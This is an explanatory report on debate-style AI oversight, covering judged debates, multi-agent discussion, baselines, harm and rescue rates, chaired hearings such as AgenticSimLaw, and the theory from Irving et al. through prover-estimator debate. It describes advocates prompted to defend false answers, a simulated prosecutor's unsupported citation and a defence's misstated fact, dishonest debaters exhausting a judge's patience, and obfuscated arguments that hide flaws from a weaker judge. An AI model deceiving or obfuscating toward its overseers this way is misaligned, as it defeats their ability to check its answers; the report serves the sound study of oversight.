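# Debate before an AI judge: how opposing advocates and a presiding chair reach verdicts, and when those verdicts go wrong

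## What is debate-style adjudication, and what is it compared with?

In debate-style adjudication, two AI language models argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either another model or a person, reads the arguments and decides between them. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Researchers now also use it to grade other models' answers and to decide contested cases.

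A shop might use debate-style adjudication to rule on a refund when a customer says a coffee machine arrived cracked but the courier's record shows an undamaged parcel. One model argues for the refund, another argues against it, and each replies to the other. A third model reads both sides and rules. The two arguing models are the advocates (many papers write "debaters"), the record of their speeches is the transcript, and the ruling is the verdict. Most papers call whoever rules the judge. A chair is a judge that also runs the hearing by setting the order of speeches, asking for evidence such as a photograph of the box, and deciding when it has heard enough.

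Experiments need cases with a known answer, so *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) builds its cases from detective stories. One advocate accuses the culprit and the other accuses an innocent suspect. Both can read the whole story, and neither may invent facts. Each gives a scene reconstruction, an argument and a rebuttal, so the judge reads six speeches. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), advocates are instructed to win, to defend their assigned statements for three rounds and never to concede. In a set-up like this, one advocate always argues for something false because the experimenters told it to.

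In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), the adjudicator makes no arguments, holds no belief of its own and does not see the arguers' assigned personas, on the grounds that models arguing without a separate evaluator tend to agree too early. Yu (2025), in *When AIs Judge AIs*, describes CourtEval, where a "grader" scores a text, a critic attacks it and a defender supports it, and the grader then revises the score. A system named DEBATE splits the chair's role between a "commander" that coordinates the exchange and a separate model that does the scoring.

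### Discussion without a judge

The word "debate" also covers a different procedure, multi-agent discussion, and many papers with "debate" in their titles study it. *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate* (Li, Liu and Yuen, 2026) uses a standard version. Three copies of one model answer a multiple-choice question independently, then read each other's answers and revise their own over three rounds. The final majority answer is the group's answer. The copies have no sides to defend, and no outside judge decides the result.

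*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separates debate from discussion for this reason, and evidence on one does not transfer directly to the other. In discussion, the voters stop being independent. After twelve rounds in *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three discussing models were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 when each model reconsidered alone for the same number of rounds. Wrong unanimous answers became more common, and accuracy hardly improved on a simple vote taken at the start. A judge who reads two assigned advocates avoids this problem because the advocates' agreement never enters the verdict. The judge can still change a right answer to a wrong one after reading a bad argument, so some figures from discussion experiments are useful later in this report.

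### The baselines

An experimenter who wants to know what the speeches contributed has to compare the verdict with one reached some other way.

In direct judging, the judge answers the question alone, as when the shop's third model reads the file and rules without hearing any arguments. In answer-only judging, the judge also sees the answer or answers that the stronger models propose, but no arguments for them. Both are called single-shot judging because the judge makes one judgement without speeches. In consultancy, one model argues for one answer without an opponent, and in many versions the judge can question it. Some papers call direct judging "naive" or "direct QA", and answer-only judging "no-transcript" or "opening-only consultancy", so results are easy to misread.

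Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), they assigned the consultant an answer to defend, and that answer was correct half the time. This matches a debate in which one advocate is right and the other wrong, but it also means that in half the sessions the judge hears only the case for the wrong answer. Two later variants are harder for debate to beat. In open consultancy, one of the formats in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), the consultant chooses which answer to defend. In double consultancy, two consultants argue without replying to each other.

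*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports the best-known early figures. Human judges were right 60% of the time on their own, 78% with a consultant and 88% after a debate; for model judges the figures were 48%, 54% and 76%. The advocates could read the passage the questions were about but the judges could not, so part of the gain from 60% to 88% comes from the advocates' access to the text.

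Debate can beat consultancy without beating single-shot judging, because a lone advocate can make a judge less accurate than they would have been unaided. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate claims about COVID-19 as true or false, before and after hearing from GPT-4o. Accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy and rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate. Debate's headline lead over consultancy is ten points, but it improved on the judges' initial accuracy by about seven.

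Debate can even beat consultancy without improving on a judge who sees only the answer. Seeing this in the 2026 results requires two measures besides accuracy. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts as right. Macro-F1 is the average of two scores from 0 to 1, one for the judge's "right" verdicts and one for its "wrong" verdicts, each of which is high only if the judge finds most such cases and raises few false alarms. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a companion post to their paper, explains why they prefer macro-F1 to accuracy. One of their judges always agreed with the consultant, which gave it 60.8% accuracy because the consultant was usually right, but a macro-F1 of only 0.378. A commenter objected that macro-F1 favours any judge that divides its verdicts more evenly, even a random one. Elasky and colleagues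 agreed that macro-F1 depends on this division and recomputed their results with Youden's J, which is zero for random guessing. They report that debate's advantage survived in all five pairings of advocate and judge where they had found one.

In their experiments, one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker judge rules on it. On 721 mathematics problems with the open-weight gpt-oss models, the judge scored 0.750 when shown only the answer, 0.746 after debate and 0.682 after consultancy. On 120 abstract puzzles with Gemini models, debate scored highest at 0.906, followed by consultancy at 0.766 and the answer alone at 0.719. An earlier study by Elasky and Nakasako, from February 2026, found that answer-only judging matched or beat the formats with speeches in nearly every condition, so whatever those formats gained over direct judging came from showing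 the judge a stronger model's answer. Comparing debate with answer-only judging isolates the effect of the arguments, but many debate papers don't include this comparison.

### An objection to judge accuracy

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) argue in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* that judge accuracy is itself a flawed measure, whatever baseline debate is compared with. They imagine a protocol called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer freely and the judge always believes it. Current models mostly choose the true answer (Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in over 90% of a sample of school mathematics problems), so OpenTrust would score very well without providing any oversight. They also object to the usual comparison with consultancy. In their view, finding that debate beats a consultant who is wrong half the time only shows that hearing both sides is better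 than hearing just the wrong side half the time.

What they want to know is whether a model does better with the judge by telling the truth than by lying. Their agent score difference measures this:

agent score difference = log(belief in a truthful agent) − log(belief in a lying agent)

The two beliefs come from separate runs, one in which the agent argues for the true answer and one in which it argues for the false answer, so they need not add up to 1. If the judge believes the agent with probability 0.8 when it tells the truth and 0.6 when it lies, the difference is log(0.8) − log(0.6), or about 0.29 in natural logarithms. If the judge believes it with probability 0.8 in both runs, the difference is zero, and the agent has no incentive to argue for the true answer. When two identical advocates speak simultaneously, both runs produce the same transcript, so the difference measures judge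 accuracy. In consultancy it is not equivalent to judge accuracy, which is why the paper calls the standard comparison incorrect.

The measure was tested on 100 school mathematics problems, with GPT-4o-mini as judge and a squared-error version of the score. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42 depending on its format, the judge alone scored 1.24, and consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37. Debate therefore led consultancy by about one point and the unaided judge by less than 0.2. This was a small demonstration with models from 2024. The models were also prompted to lie, and a model that deceives without being told to may argue differently.

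Whether to give up accuracy for this measure seems to depend on what the verdicts are for. A laboratory that trains advocates on the verdicts needs truth to be rewarded more than lying. The shop with its refund disputes mostly wants correct rulings, so accuracy is still the right measure there, provided the shop also tracks how the debate affected verdicts that were already right.

### Harm, rescue and the break-even point

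Suppose the judge gives a provisional verdict before the debate and a final one after it. Let p be the share of provisional verdicts that are right. The harm rate h is the share of those right verdicts that are wrong after the debate, and the rescue rate r is the share of initially wrong verdicts that are right after it. Then

accuracy after the debate = p(1 − h) + (1 − p)r

This exceeds p only when (1 − p)r is larger than ph, which is the same as

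r/h > p/(1 − p)

Suppose the shop has 100 disputes and the judge initially gets 85 right. With a harm rate of 10%, the debate makes 8.5 of those wrong, and with a rescue rate of 30%, it corrects 4.5 of the other 15. The shop ends with 81 right rulings, even though the debate was three times as likely to correct a wrong verdict as to change a right one to wrong. To break even at p = 0.85, that ratio would have to be about 5.7.

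The same two rates give quite different results at other starting points:

| Right before the debate | r/h needed to break even | Right after, with h = 10% and r = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 66% |
| 75% | 3 | 75% |
| 85% | 5.7 | 81% |
| 90% | 9 | 84% |
| 95% | 19 | 87% |

Several 2026 papers on models that revise their answers arrive at this condition under other names. The ratio of nine at 90% accuracy appears in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026). *Correction and Corruption* (2026) shows that at 95% accuracy, even a 100% rescue rate cannot make up for a harm rate above 1 in 19. The table holds h and r fixed to simplify the arithmetic, but in practice both vary with the judge, the advocates and the cases. A more accurate judge may well be harder to talk out of a right answer, but its remaining errors may also be harder to correct.

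In the study by Rahman and colleagues, nearly all of debate's advantage over consultancy among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 came from overturning fewer right verdicts. Debate overturned 20 of 149 right verdicts, a harm rate of 13%, while consultancy overturned 52 of 144, or 36%. Debate rescued 36 of 83 wrong verdicts, or 43%, and consultancy rescued 35 of 83. Comparing accuracies alone would not show this pattern. Among judges sceptical of the scientific consensus, there was no clear difference between debate and consultancy.

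Discussion experiments provide examples closer to the break-even point. In one run by Li and colleagues with the model GLM-4.6, the initial majority was right on 152 of 200 questions. Discussion lost 6 of these and rescued 5 of the other 48. The rescue rate was about 2.6 times the harm rate, but breaking even required a ratio of about 3.2, so accuracy fell from 76.0% to 75.5%. That small drop reflects changed outcomes on 11 questions. In *SLMJury* (2026), a panel of small models that graded answers began at 87.81% accuracy, where the rescue rate must be about seven times the harm rate to break even, and fell to 87.04%.

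The harm from discussion has to be weighed against the corrections it produces. Li and colleagues calculated what would have happened across all 6,925 of their discussions if the initial majority had stood. That policy prevents 251 losses of a right answer but gives up 804 corrections, so it is worthwhile only if a user considers a spoiled right answer more than three times as bad as a missed correction. That view is reasonable in some uses, and it makes the condition stricter. If a spoiled verdict counts w times as much as a rescued one, r/h has to exceed w × p/(1 − p).

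Two measurement choices can distort h and r. If the provisional verdict comes from direct judging, the debate is credited with correcting every error that the judge would have corrected just by seeing a stronger model's answer. The answer-only verdict is therefore a better starting point for testing the arguments. Some verdicts also change simply because the judge considers the case a second time. *Who Convinced Whom?* controls for this in discussions by giving a comparison group the same number of rounds to reconsider alone. The equivalent for a judged debate is to ask the same judge for a second verdict without any speeches, which shows how often verdicts flip without the advocates' influence.

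## How does a debate run from the assignment of sides to the verdict?

Most judged debates run for a fixed number of rounds and end with the judge picking a winner. There are often three to five rounds, according to *Verdict* (2025), which describes a software library for building AI judges. Designers vary almost every other step but seldom test the variations one at a time. In *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026) reviewed 151 set-ups from 141 studies and concluded that researchers mostly choose designs by convention. Their survey covers discussions as well as debates, and only 38.4% of the set-ups include a judge.

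### Who argues for what

Assigning the sides guarantees a disagreement. If two copies of the same model choose for themselves, they will often pick the same answer, which leaves the judge with nothing to compare. But under assignment, one advocate may have to defend an answer it would never have chosen, and Motger and colleagues warn that this can force a conflict on questions that don't need one. When advocates choose freely, they debate only where they disagree, but the judge can also learn from which answer each one picks, because a strong model usually chooses correctly.

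Some answers are easier to defend than others, so an advocate can win because of its side. In debates about science-fiction stories that the judge could not read, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* measured an advocate's skill by having each pair debate twice, swapping sides, and averaging the advocate's win rates. A fake-news detector in Motger and colleagues' survey has its prosecution and defence swap sides between rounds.

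The designer also has to decide whether the advocates defend rival answers or one attacks an answer the other has proposed. In a proposer-critic debate, the critic only needs to find a fault, not supply a better answer. If the critic is free to agree, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, the lack of an attack also gives the judge evidence. The designer can also set how hard the critic presses. The DEBATE system, for example, varies this from weakly to strictly negative.

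### Speeches, quotations and questions

Advocates can speak in turn or at the same time. In the detective-story debates of *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, they alternate. The second speaker can reply directly to the first, but one side always opens and the other always has the last word. With simultaneous speeches, both advocates write each round's speeches after seeing only the earlier rounds. Neither gets an advantage from speaking order, but every reply comes a round late, and new arguments in the final round go unanswered. In the survey, 42.4% of set-ups use sequential speeches, 47.0% simultaneous ones and 8.0% a mixture. Few of the sequential designs control for order, although it can affect the outcome.

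Extra rounds give an advocate more chances to expose a fault, but they also give the judge more to read, and model judges tend to favour longer arguments. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* limits each advocate to 150 words in each of three rounds, for a transcript of up to 900 words. A consultant gets 300 words a round, so the judge reads the same amount either way, and debate's lead over consultancy can't come from extra text. However, the consultant has twice as much space to make its case as each advocate.

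In the same experiment, software compares each quotation with the story and marks it as verified if the words match exactly and unverified if they don't. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations. Without this check, the advocate for the wrong answer could invent a version of the story in which it was right, and the judge couldn't tell. A verified quotation can still mislead out of context, and the check doesn't help an advocate that picks the wrong passage. The researchers read every debate that a human judge got wrong and found that the most common cause was a weak case from the advocate with the right answer, usually because it had chosen its quotations badly.

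In an interactive version, the judge could comment after each round or put a question to either advocate, and everyone saw the question. Human judges were exactly as accurate with questions as without them, even though questions let a judge direct the advocates to whatever was still unclear. This surprised the researchers. The result comes from people judging stories they could not read, so it may not hold for model judges or for judges who have the whole file.

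### What a chair can add

A judge who asks questions already does part of a chair's job. A chair can also set the agenda by deciding which disputed points the advocates should address, stop the debate when more speeches would add nothing, and break ties. In the survey by Motger and colleagues, 17.2% of set-ups have a leader or moderator. Most of these leaders and moderators manage turns and speakers. The moderator in Co-STORM also steers the discussion and changes who takes part, and the one in SMoA selects which contributions go forward. An agent called a moderator may in fact do a judge's work. In *Debating Truth* (2025), the "Moderator" of a claim-checking system turns the arguments of two opposed advocates into a verdict.

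Legal simulations copy real proceedings more closely. *LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes SimCourt, which simulates the trial procedure of Chinese criminal courts, and AgentMediation, which simulates a five-stage civil mediation. These fixed procedures set much of the agenda in advance, so the presiding model has less to decide.

The simplest way to let a model decide when to stop a debate is to give it a list of rules. *Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (2025) has a model play a teacher who hosts a debate between two learners. The teacher may end the debate when one learner changes its answer, when the learners are repeating themselves, or when both have defended their views well enough, and should end it after more than three rounds. But the teacher's prompt includes the correct answer, so the simulation can't show how well a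 chair would choose when to stop without knowing that answer.

Hu, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Moderator*, trained a chair that doesn't have this help. Two small models answer a question and revise their answers after reading each other's, for up to five rounds. After each round the chair sees the question and the current answers, and either continues or stops and gives a final answer. During training it earned a reward for stopping when at least one model had the right answer, for continuing when neither did, and for giving the right answer itself. The researchers also tested its two powers separately, with these results for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentages of 500 questions per benchmark:

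| Set-up | School maths (GSM8K) | Harder maths (MATH500) | Multi-step yes/no questions (StrategyQA) | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model reasoning step by step, no debate | 83.4 | 33.6 | 67.4 | 62.6 |
| Untrained chair stops and rules | 79.8 | 33.8 | 68.8 | 61.6 |
| Trained chair only rules, after three rounds | 81.8 | 28.0 | 62.0 | 63.6 |
| Trained chair only stops, another model rules | 80.4 | 33.6 | 66.8 | 62.2 |
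| Trained chair stops and rules | 83.8 | 35.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 |

A model that was told to act as chair but not trained for it did not clearly beat the single model on any of the four benchmarks, and it did worse on school mathematics. The trained chair did best when it controlled both decisions; controlling only one did not reliably help. It beat the single model by 4.6 points on the last two benchmarks but by only 0.4 and 2.2 points on the two mathematics benchmarks. With 500 questions, those smaller leads could be due to chance.

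On the general-knowledge questions, the trained chair gave 28 more right answers than the untrained chair because training made it much better at recognising a right answer when one of the models had found it. It gave a wrong answer on only 15 such questions, compared with 77 for the untrained chair. This outweighed the loss from using fewer rounds, as the right answer had come up on 351 questions by the time the trained chair stopped, compared with 385 for the untrained chair.

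These models had no assigned sides, so the experiment was a chaired discussion rather than a debate between advocates. Hu and colleagues deliberately limited the chair to continuing or stopping the discussion, and left requests for counterexamples or checks to future work. No one appears to have measured the separate effect of a model chair's agenda or questions on a debate between assigned advocates. The closest evidence is the finding that human judges gained nothing from asking questions.

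In 4.0% of the surveyed set-ups, the judge is only a tie-breaker, stepping in when the models can't agree among themselves. Two assigned advocates never vote, so the nearest thing to a tie is a verdict that changes with the order of the speeches. In the science-fiction debates, the model judges read each transcript twice, with the advocates' positions in it swapped, because the researchers had found this kind of bias. A shop that handled refund disputes this way would need a rule for split verdicts, such as sending them to a person.

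### Kinds of verdict

Most judged debates end in a forced choice, where the judge must name one of the two answers. This is harmless when the two answers cover every possibility. The coffee machine's buyer either gets a refund or doesn't, so one of those rulings must be right. But suppose one advocate argues that the courier cracked the machine and the other argues that the customer dropped it, when it actually left the factory cracked. The judge can only answer "courier" or "customer", so either verdict will be wrong.

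Asking for a confidence score as well doesn't solve this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge assigns a 6% probability to the courier having done it, 2% to the customer, and 92% to neither. If it can only divide its confidence between the two advocates, "courier" gets 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02), or 75%. The verdict looks fairly confident even though the judge assigned a 92% probability to both advocates being wrong. Experiments that always pair a right answer with a wrong one can't detect this error, because "neither" is never the right verdict in them.

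A ban on abstaining is a different restriction. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), models discuss a logic puzzle and must label each player a knight, a knave or a spy, with "unknown" forbidden. One of the three labels is always right, so the models can still answer correctly, but readers can't tell which labels are guesses. The rule applies to the models in the discussion, but it would hide a judge's guesses in the same way.

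Motger and colleagues list categories of resolution that include votes, scores, averages, consensus and the evaluation of arguments, but none for rejecting every answer. A designer could add one by having the judge rule on each answer separately, so that it could mark both as wrong. Proposer-critic debate already allows this for a single answer, since the judge can reject the proposal without endorsing an alternative.

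An "unresolved" verdict means that the arguments haven't settled the matter and either side may still be right. One way to get such a verdict is to set aside cases where the judge's confidence is low. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, human judges gave their confidence on a scale from 5% to 95%. Keeping only verdicts with at least 75% confidence retained 65% of the questions and raised accuracy from 88% to 94%. The judges must therefore have been right on about 77% of the questions set aside. The threshold makes sense if a person can review those questions, but otherwise it mostly throws away correct verdicts.

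### An adjudicator with a threshold

*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* builds "unresolved" into the verdict itself. The framework is for questions without a settled answer, such as whether free will exists. One model challenges part of another's position, and the defender can refute the challenge, concede or defer. The adjudicator then gives each of them a logic score and an ethics score between 0 and 1, and combines the scores using weights that add up to 1:

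challenger's total = (logic weight × challenger's logic) + (ethics weight × challenger's ethics)

defender's total = (logic weight × defender's logic) + (ethics weight × defender's ethics)

The verdict depends on the difference between the totals and on a threshold, τ:

- challenge valid, if challenger's total − defender's total ≥ τ
- rebuttal valid, if defender's total − challenger's total ≥ τ
- unresolved, in every other case

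For an invented example, suppose the defender claims that a shop should refund customers who can't prove that their parcel arrived damaged. The challenger replies that dishonest customers would exploit this and honest ones would pay for it through higher prices. The adjudicator gives the challenger 0.8 for logic and 0.4 for ethics, and the defender 0.5 for logic and 0.7 for ethics. With τ = 0.1, these (also invented) scores can produce all three verdicts:

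| Logic weight | Ethics weight | Challenger's total | Defender's total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 | Challenge valid |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.58 | Unresolved |
| 0 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.70 | Rebuttal valid |

In this example, the challenge succeeds whenever the logic weight is at least two thirds, and the rebuttal succeeds whenever it is at most one third. The person who sets the weights can therefore decide the outcome before the debate starts. The researchers saw a similar effect when they ran ten debates on free will under each of three settings, with an empiricist arguing against a believer in the supernatural. The empiricist did better when the adjudicator scored logic alone or logic and ethics together, and the believer did better when it scored ethics alone. Because the question has no agreed answer, these debates show how sensitive the verdict is to the adjudicator's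 values but can't show which setting is more accurate.

Before the next round, a defender must weaken its position after a valid challenge, strengthen it after a valid rebuttal, or record a new uncertainty after an unresolved exchange. If the threshold τ is zero, the adjudicator can't return "unresolved" and must choose a side. Even with a higher threshold, it can't return "both wrong", because it uses only the difference between the totals. Two terrible arguments with totals of 0.10 and 0.15 therefore get the same verdict as two excellent ones with 0.90 and 0.95. Requiring each side to reach a minimum score would distinguish these cases.

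### AgenticSimLaw: a hearing in seven turns

*AgenticSimLaw* (Chun, Elkins and Lee, 2026) combines many of these choices in a simulated courtroom. The task is to predict whether a young offender will be rearrested within three years, using 1,412 cases from a long-running American survey. The prosecutor argues that the person will be rearrested, and the defence argues the opposite. The prosecutor speaks first in each round of openings, rebuttals and closings, and each side drafts a private strategy before speaking. After each round, the judge privately records a prediction, a confidence level and its reasons. It gives its verdict in the seventh turn. The judge isn't a chair, because it can't question anyone or end the hearing early.

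The researchers compared the hearing with single-agent prompting on 16 small open models and called the gain over the best results from a direct request for a prediction "negligible". For the six models with published results for both methods, average accuracy was 71.7% with the direct request and 72.5% after the hearing. Always predicting "no" would score about 72%, because that is the share of people in the data who were not rearrested. A random forest, a conventional statistical method, reached 76%.

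The claimed benefit of the hearing is stability. The researchers also report F1 for the rearrests, one of the two scores that macro-F1 averages. The spread of this score between models (its standard deviation) fell from 0.08 with the direct request to 0.04 with the hearing. The spread narrowed partly because weak scores improved, such as Gemma 2's, which rose from 0.53 to 0.64. But Dolphin 3, which had the best score with the direct request, fell from 0.65 to 0.58. More even results are more useful to someone who doesn't know which model to pick than to someone who can test a few and keep the best.

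The hearing used about 9,100 tokens (the word fragments that models process) per case, compared with 500 to 800 for one model reasoning step by step. It also ran with more randomness in the models' output and on fewer cases. No comparison group used the same number of tokens without an opponent, so the experiment can't show whether the opposing speeches caused the greater stability. Chun and colleagues also found that the models' stated confidence didn't track their accuracy, which is a problem for any system designed to set aside low-confidence verdicts. They present the hearing as a research tool that nobody should use for real sentencing or parole decisions.

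The only hearing printed in detail ended in the wrong verdict. The judge had to predict whether a 22-year-old man with two prior arrests would be rearrested, and he was not. Its first recorded prediction was "no", with 40% confidence. By the time the defence opened, the prediction was "yes" with 65% confidence, and the final verdict was "yes" with 70%. The prosecutor had cited the Bureau of Justice Statistics without giving a figure or a document, and the judge repeated the citation as a reason for its verdict. The defence told the judge that its client had no high school degree, although the case file appears to record one. Both closings largely repeated the openings. A source check might have caught the unsupported citation, and a chair could have asked about the degree or stopped the hearing after the rebuttals.

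## Why might opposing advocates lead a weaker judge to the truth?

In the AgenticSimLaw hearing, an unsupported citation survived until the verdict. The theoretical case for debate assumes a much stronger opponent, one that finds the weakest point in the other side's argument and shows it to the judge. In *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), each advocate chooses its own answer, so neither has to defend a false one and both may give the same one. The judge picks the advocate that said the most useful true thing. The game is zero-sum, so one side's gain is the other's loss.

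The central claim of "AI Safety via Debate" is that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, an advocate that only wants to win does best by being honest. The paper does not claim to have proved this for human judges, and leaves it to experiments to settle for each setting.

"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a judge asking where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. The judge prefers Bali until Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full comparison of the two places, let alone of every possible destination. But strong advocates would have used better arguments if they had them, so this exchange is evidence about the exchanges that didn't happen. Similarly, an amateur can watch two Go professionals play one game and make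 a reasonable guess about who is better. Debate needs strict rules for this to work. An advocate that changes its answer partway through loses, and one exposed flaw defeats an argument, however many other points support it.

### What a simple judge can decide

Irving and colleagues back this up with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. They replace the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. The advocates get unlimited computing power. The more speeches the judge hears, the harder the questions it can decide:

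| Speeches | When the answer is "yes" | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | The judge works out "yes" alone | P (solvable in polynomial time) |
| One | Alice can show the judge a solution that passes its check | NP (solutions can be checked in polynomial time) |
| Two | Alice can make a statement that survives every reply by Bob | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question | Alice has a good answer to every reply, at every stage | PSPACE |

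PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes deciding who wins a turn-limited game of Go with perfect play. Irving and colleagues show that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play by the debaters leads to the right answer. They argue that the judge's ability would not, in principle, be what limits the system, though they don't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

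### Halving a dispute over 1,024 steps

A weak judge can settle a dispute over a long calculation if the debaters keep halving the part in dispute. Suppose a shop's accounts start from zero and have 1,024 entries. Alice added entry 700 wrongly, so she claims a closing balance that is £100 too high, and Bob disputes it. Alice must state her balance at the halfway point, and Bob says which half contains the mistake. They then repeat this on the half he picks.

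| Halving | Alice states her balance after entry | Is it right? | Entries still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | Yes | 513–1,024 |
| 2 | 768 | No | 513–768 |
| 3 | 640 | Yes | 641–768 |
| 4 | 704 | No | 641–704 |
| 5 | 672 | Yes | 673–704 |
| 6 | 688 | Yes | 689–704 |
| 7 | 696 | Yes | 697–704 |
| 8 | 700 | No | 697–700 |
| 9 | 698 | Yes | 699–700 |
| 10 | 699 | Yes | 700 |

The judge takes Alice's balance after entry 699, adds entry 700, and sees that the result doesn't match her next balance. The disputed stretch always starts from a correct balance and ends on a wrong one, so it must contain a mistake. Alice can invent more false balances, but that only changes where the mistake turns up. If her accounts are correct, any entry Bob leads the judge to will check out, and Bob loses. Narrowing a million entries down to one would take only 20 halvings.

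This depends on Bob knowing which of Alice's balances are right, so he must be able to do the whole calculation himself. The judge must also get the last addition right. The 2018 version works only for deterministic calculations, where the same inputs always give the same result.

A human judge also needs patience. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes a dishonest advocate that raises one complication after another until the judge runs out of patience and falls back on a first impression. Irving and colleagues suggest that above some threshold of judging ability, the advocates' ability is practically the only limit, but they don't know whether people are above it. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Irving and Askell argued similarly in 2019 that debate usefully amplifies a judge only if the judge is already good enough.

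### An experiment with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to debate in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier that saw only four or six pixels of each image. Two search programs acted as advocates, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels. Neither could fake a pixel, but the one arguing for the wrong digit could choose misleading ones. Before each move, the programs tried out 10,000 continuations, using the judge to see what would persuade it.

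| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | After debate, liar can change its answer | After debate, liar commits to one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

For the last column, the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded. Debate still did far better than random pixels. With four pixels, most of the improvement disappeared if the liar could switch answers, so the rule against switching is important.

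The result is encouraging about honesty under near-optimal play, but the comparison probably overstates how much debate helps. The honest advocate chose half of the pixels, and well-chosen pixels would probably help the judge even without an opponent. The experiment has no baseline that separates this help from the effect of having an opponent.

### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) describes debates between people that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran in 2020, mostly on simple but counterintuitive physics questions. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, but neither could find the mistake. They called this problem obfuscated arguments.

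In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) use prime numbers to show how a debater can win with a false claim. Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't produce the factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice splits the possible factors into ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims must be false, but he can only guess which. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice's claim about that range is true, and she wins the debate even though the number isn't prime.

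In the accounts example, Bob could find the mistake by redoing the additions. Here the same method would take him impossibly long, while Alice can make her argument with almost no effort. Lying is therefore easier than refuting the lie, which is the reverse of the central claim. Giving both advocates more computing power doesn't obviously help, because Alice can pick a larger number.

### Writing out the whole argument

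*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024; first published in 2023) avoids the problem by making the advocates write out all their reasoning, instead of summarising it and expanding only the disputed part. Alice could not write out a check of every possible factor of a huge number, so she can no longer make that argument.

If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest advocate needs a number of steps proportional to T × log T, and the judge needs a fixed number of human judgements, however long the reasoning is. This holds even if the dishonest advocate has unlimited computing power, and a version of the result also holds when human judgements vary at random. For instance, if a model drafts a long contract, a person would have to rule on only a few of its sentences.

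These proofs depend on having two opponents. Computer scientists already had methods that let a weak checker verify the claims of one powerful but untrusted machine. Those methods need a precise mathematical definition of the task, and they fail if part of the task is a human judgement that the checker can get only by asking. Having two machines compete makes efficient checking possible again in these cases.

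*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (2026) points out that the 2018 proposal mentions its zero-sum game without analysing it. An appendix to the 2023 version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* sets out such a game. If the judge accepts Alice's answer with probability P, Alice's expected payoff is P and Bob's is 1 − P. If a protocol meets the paper's conditions, the side with the right answer has a strategy that earns it a higher expected payoff than its opponent, whatever the opponent does.

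The main condition is that the model can write out its reasoning in steps that people could check given enough time. That seems realistic for some contracts and calculations. The condition is harder to meet when a model reaches an answer by something closer to intuition, and writing everything down loses the efficiency that made halving attractive.

### Putting a probability on each part

Prover-estimator debate, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keeps the step-by-step narrowing but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. The debate moves to that subclaim and continues until a human judges the last one. Alice gains when she correctly identifies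 an error in Bob's probabilities, with larger errors earning her more, and Bob loses the same amount.

Suppose that one subclaim in ten is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice probably picks a true one, so Bob is off by only 0.1, or by about 0.01 if she does the same in the next round, and so she earns very little. Bob also gives a probability for her main claim at the start, and she does badly there too because he knows that the number isn't prime.

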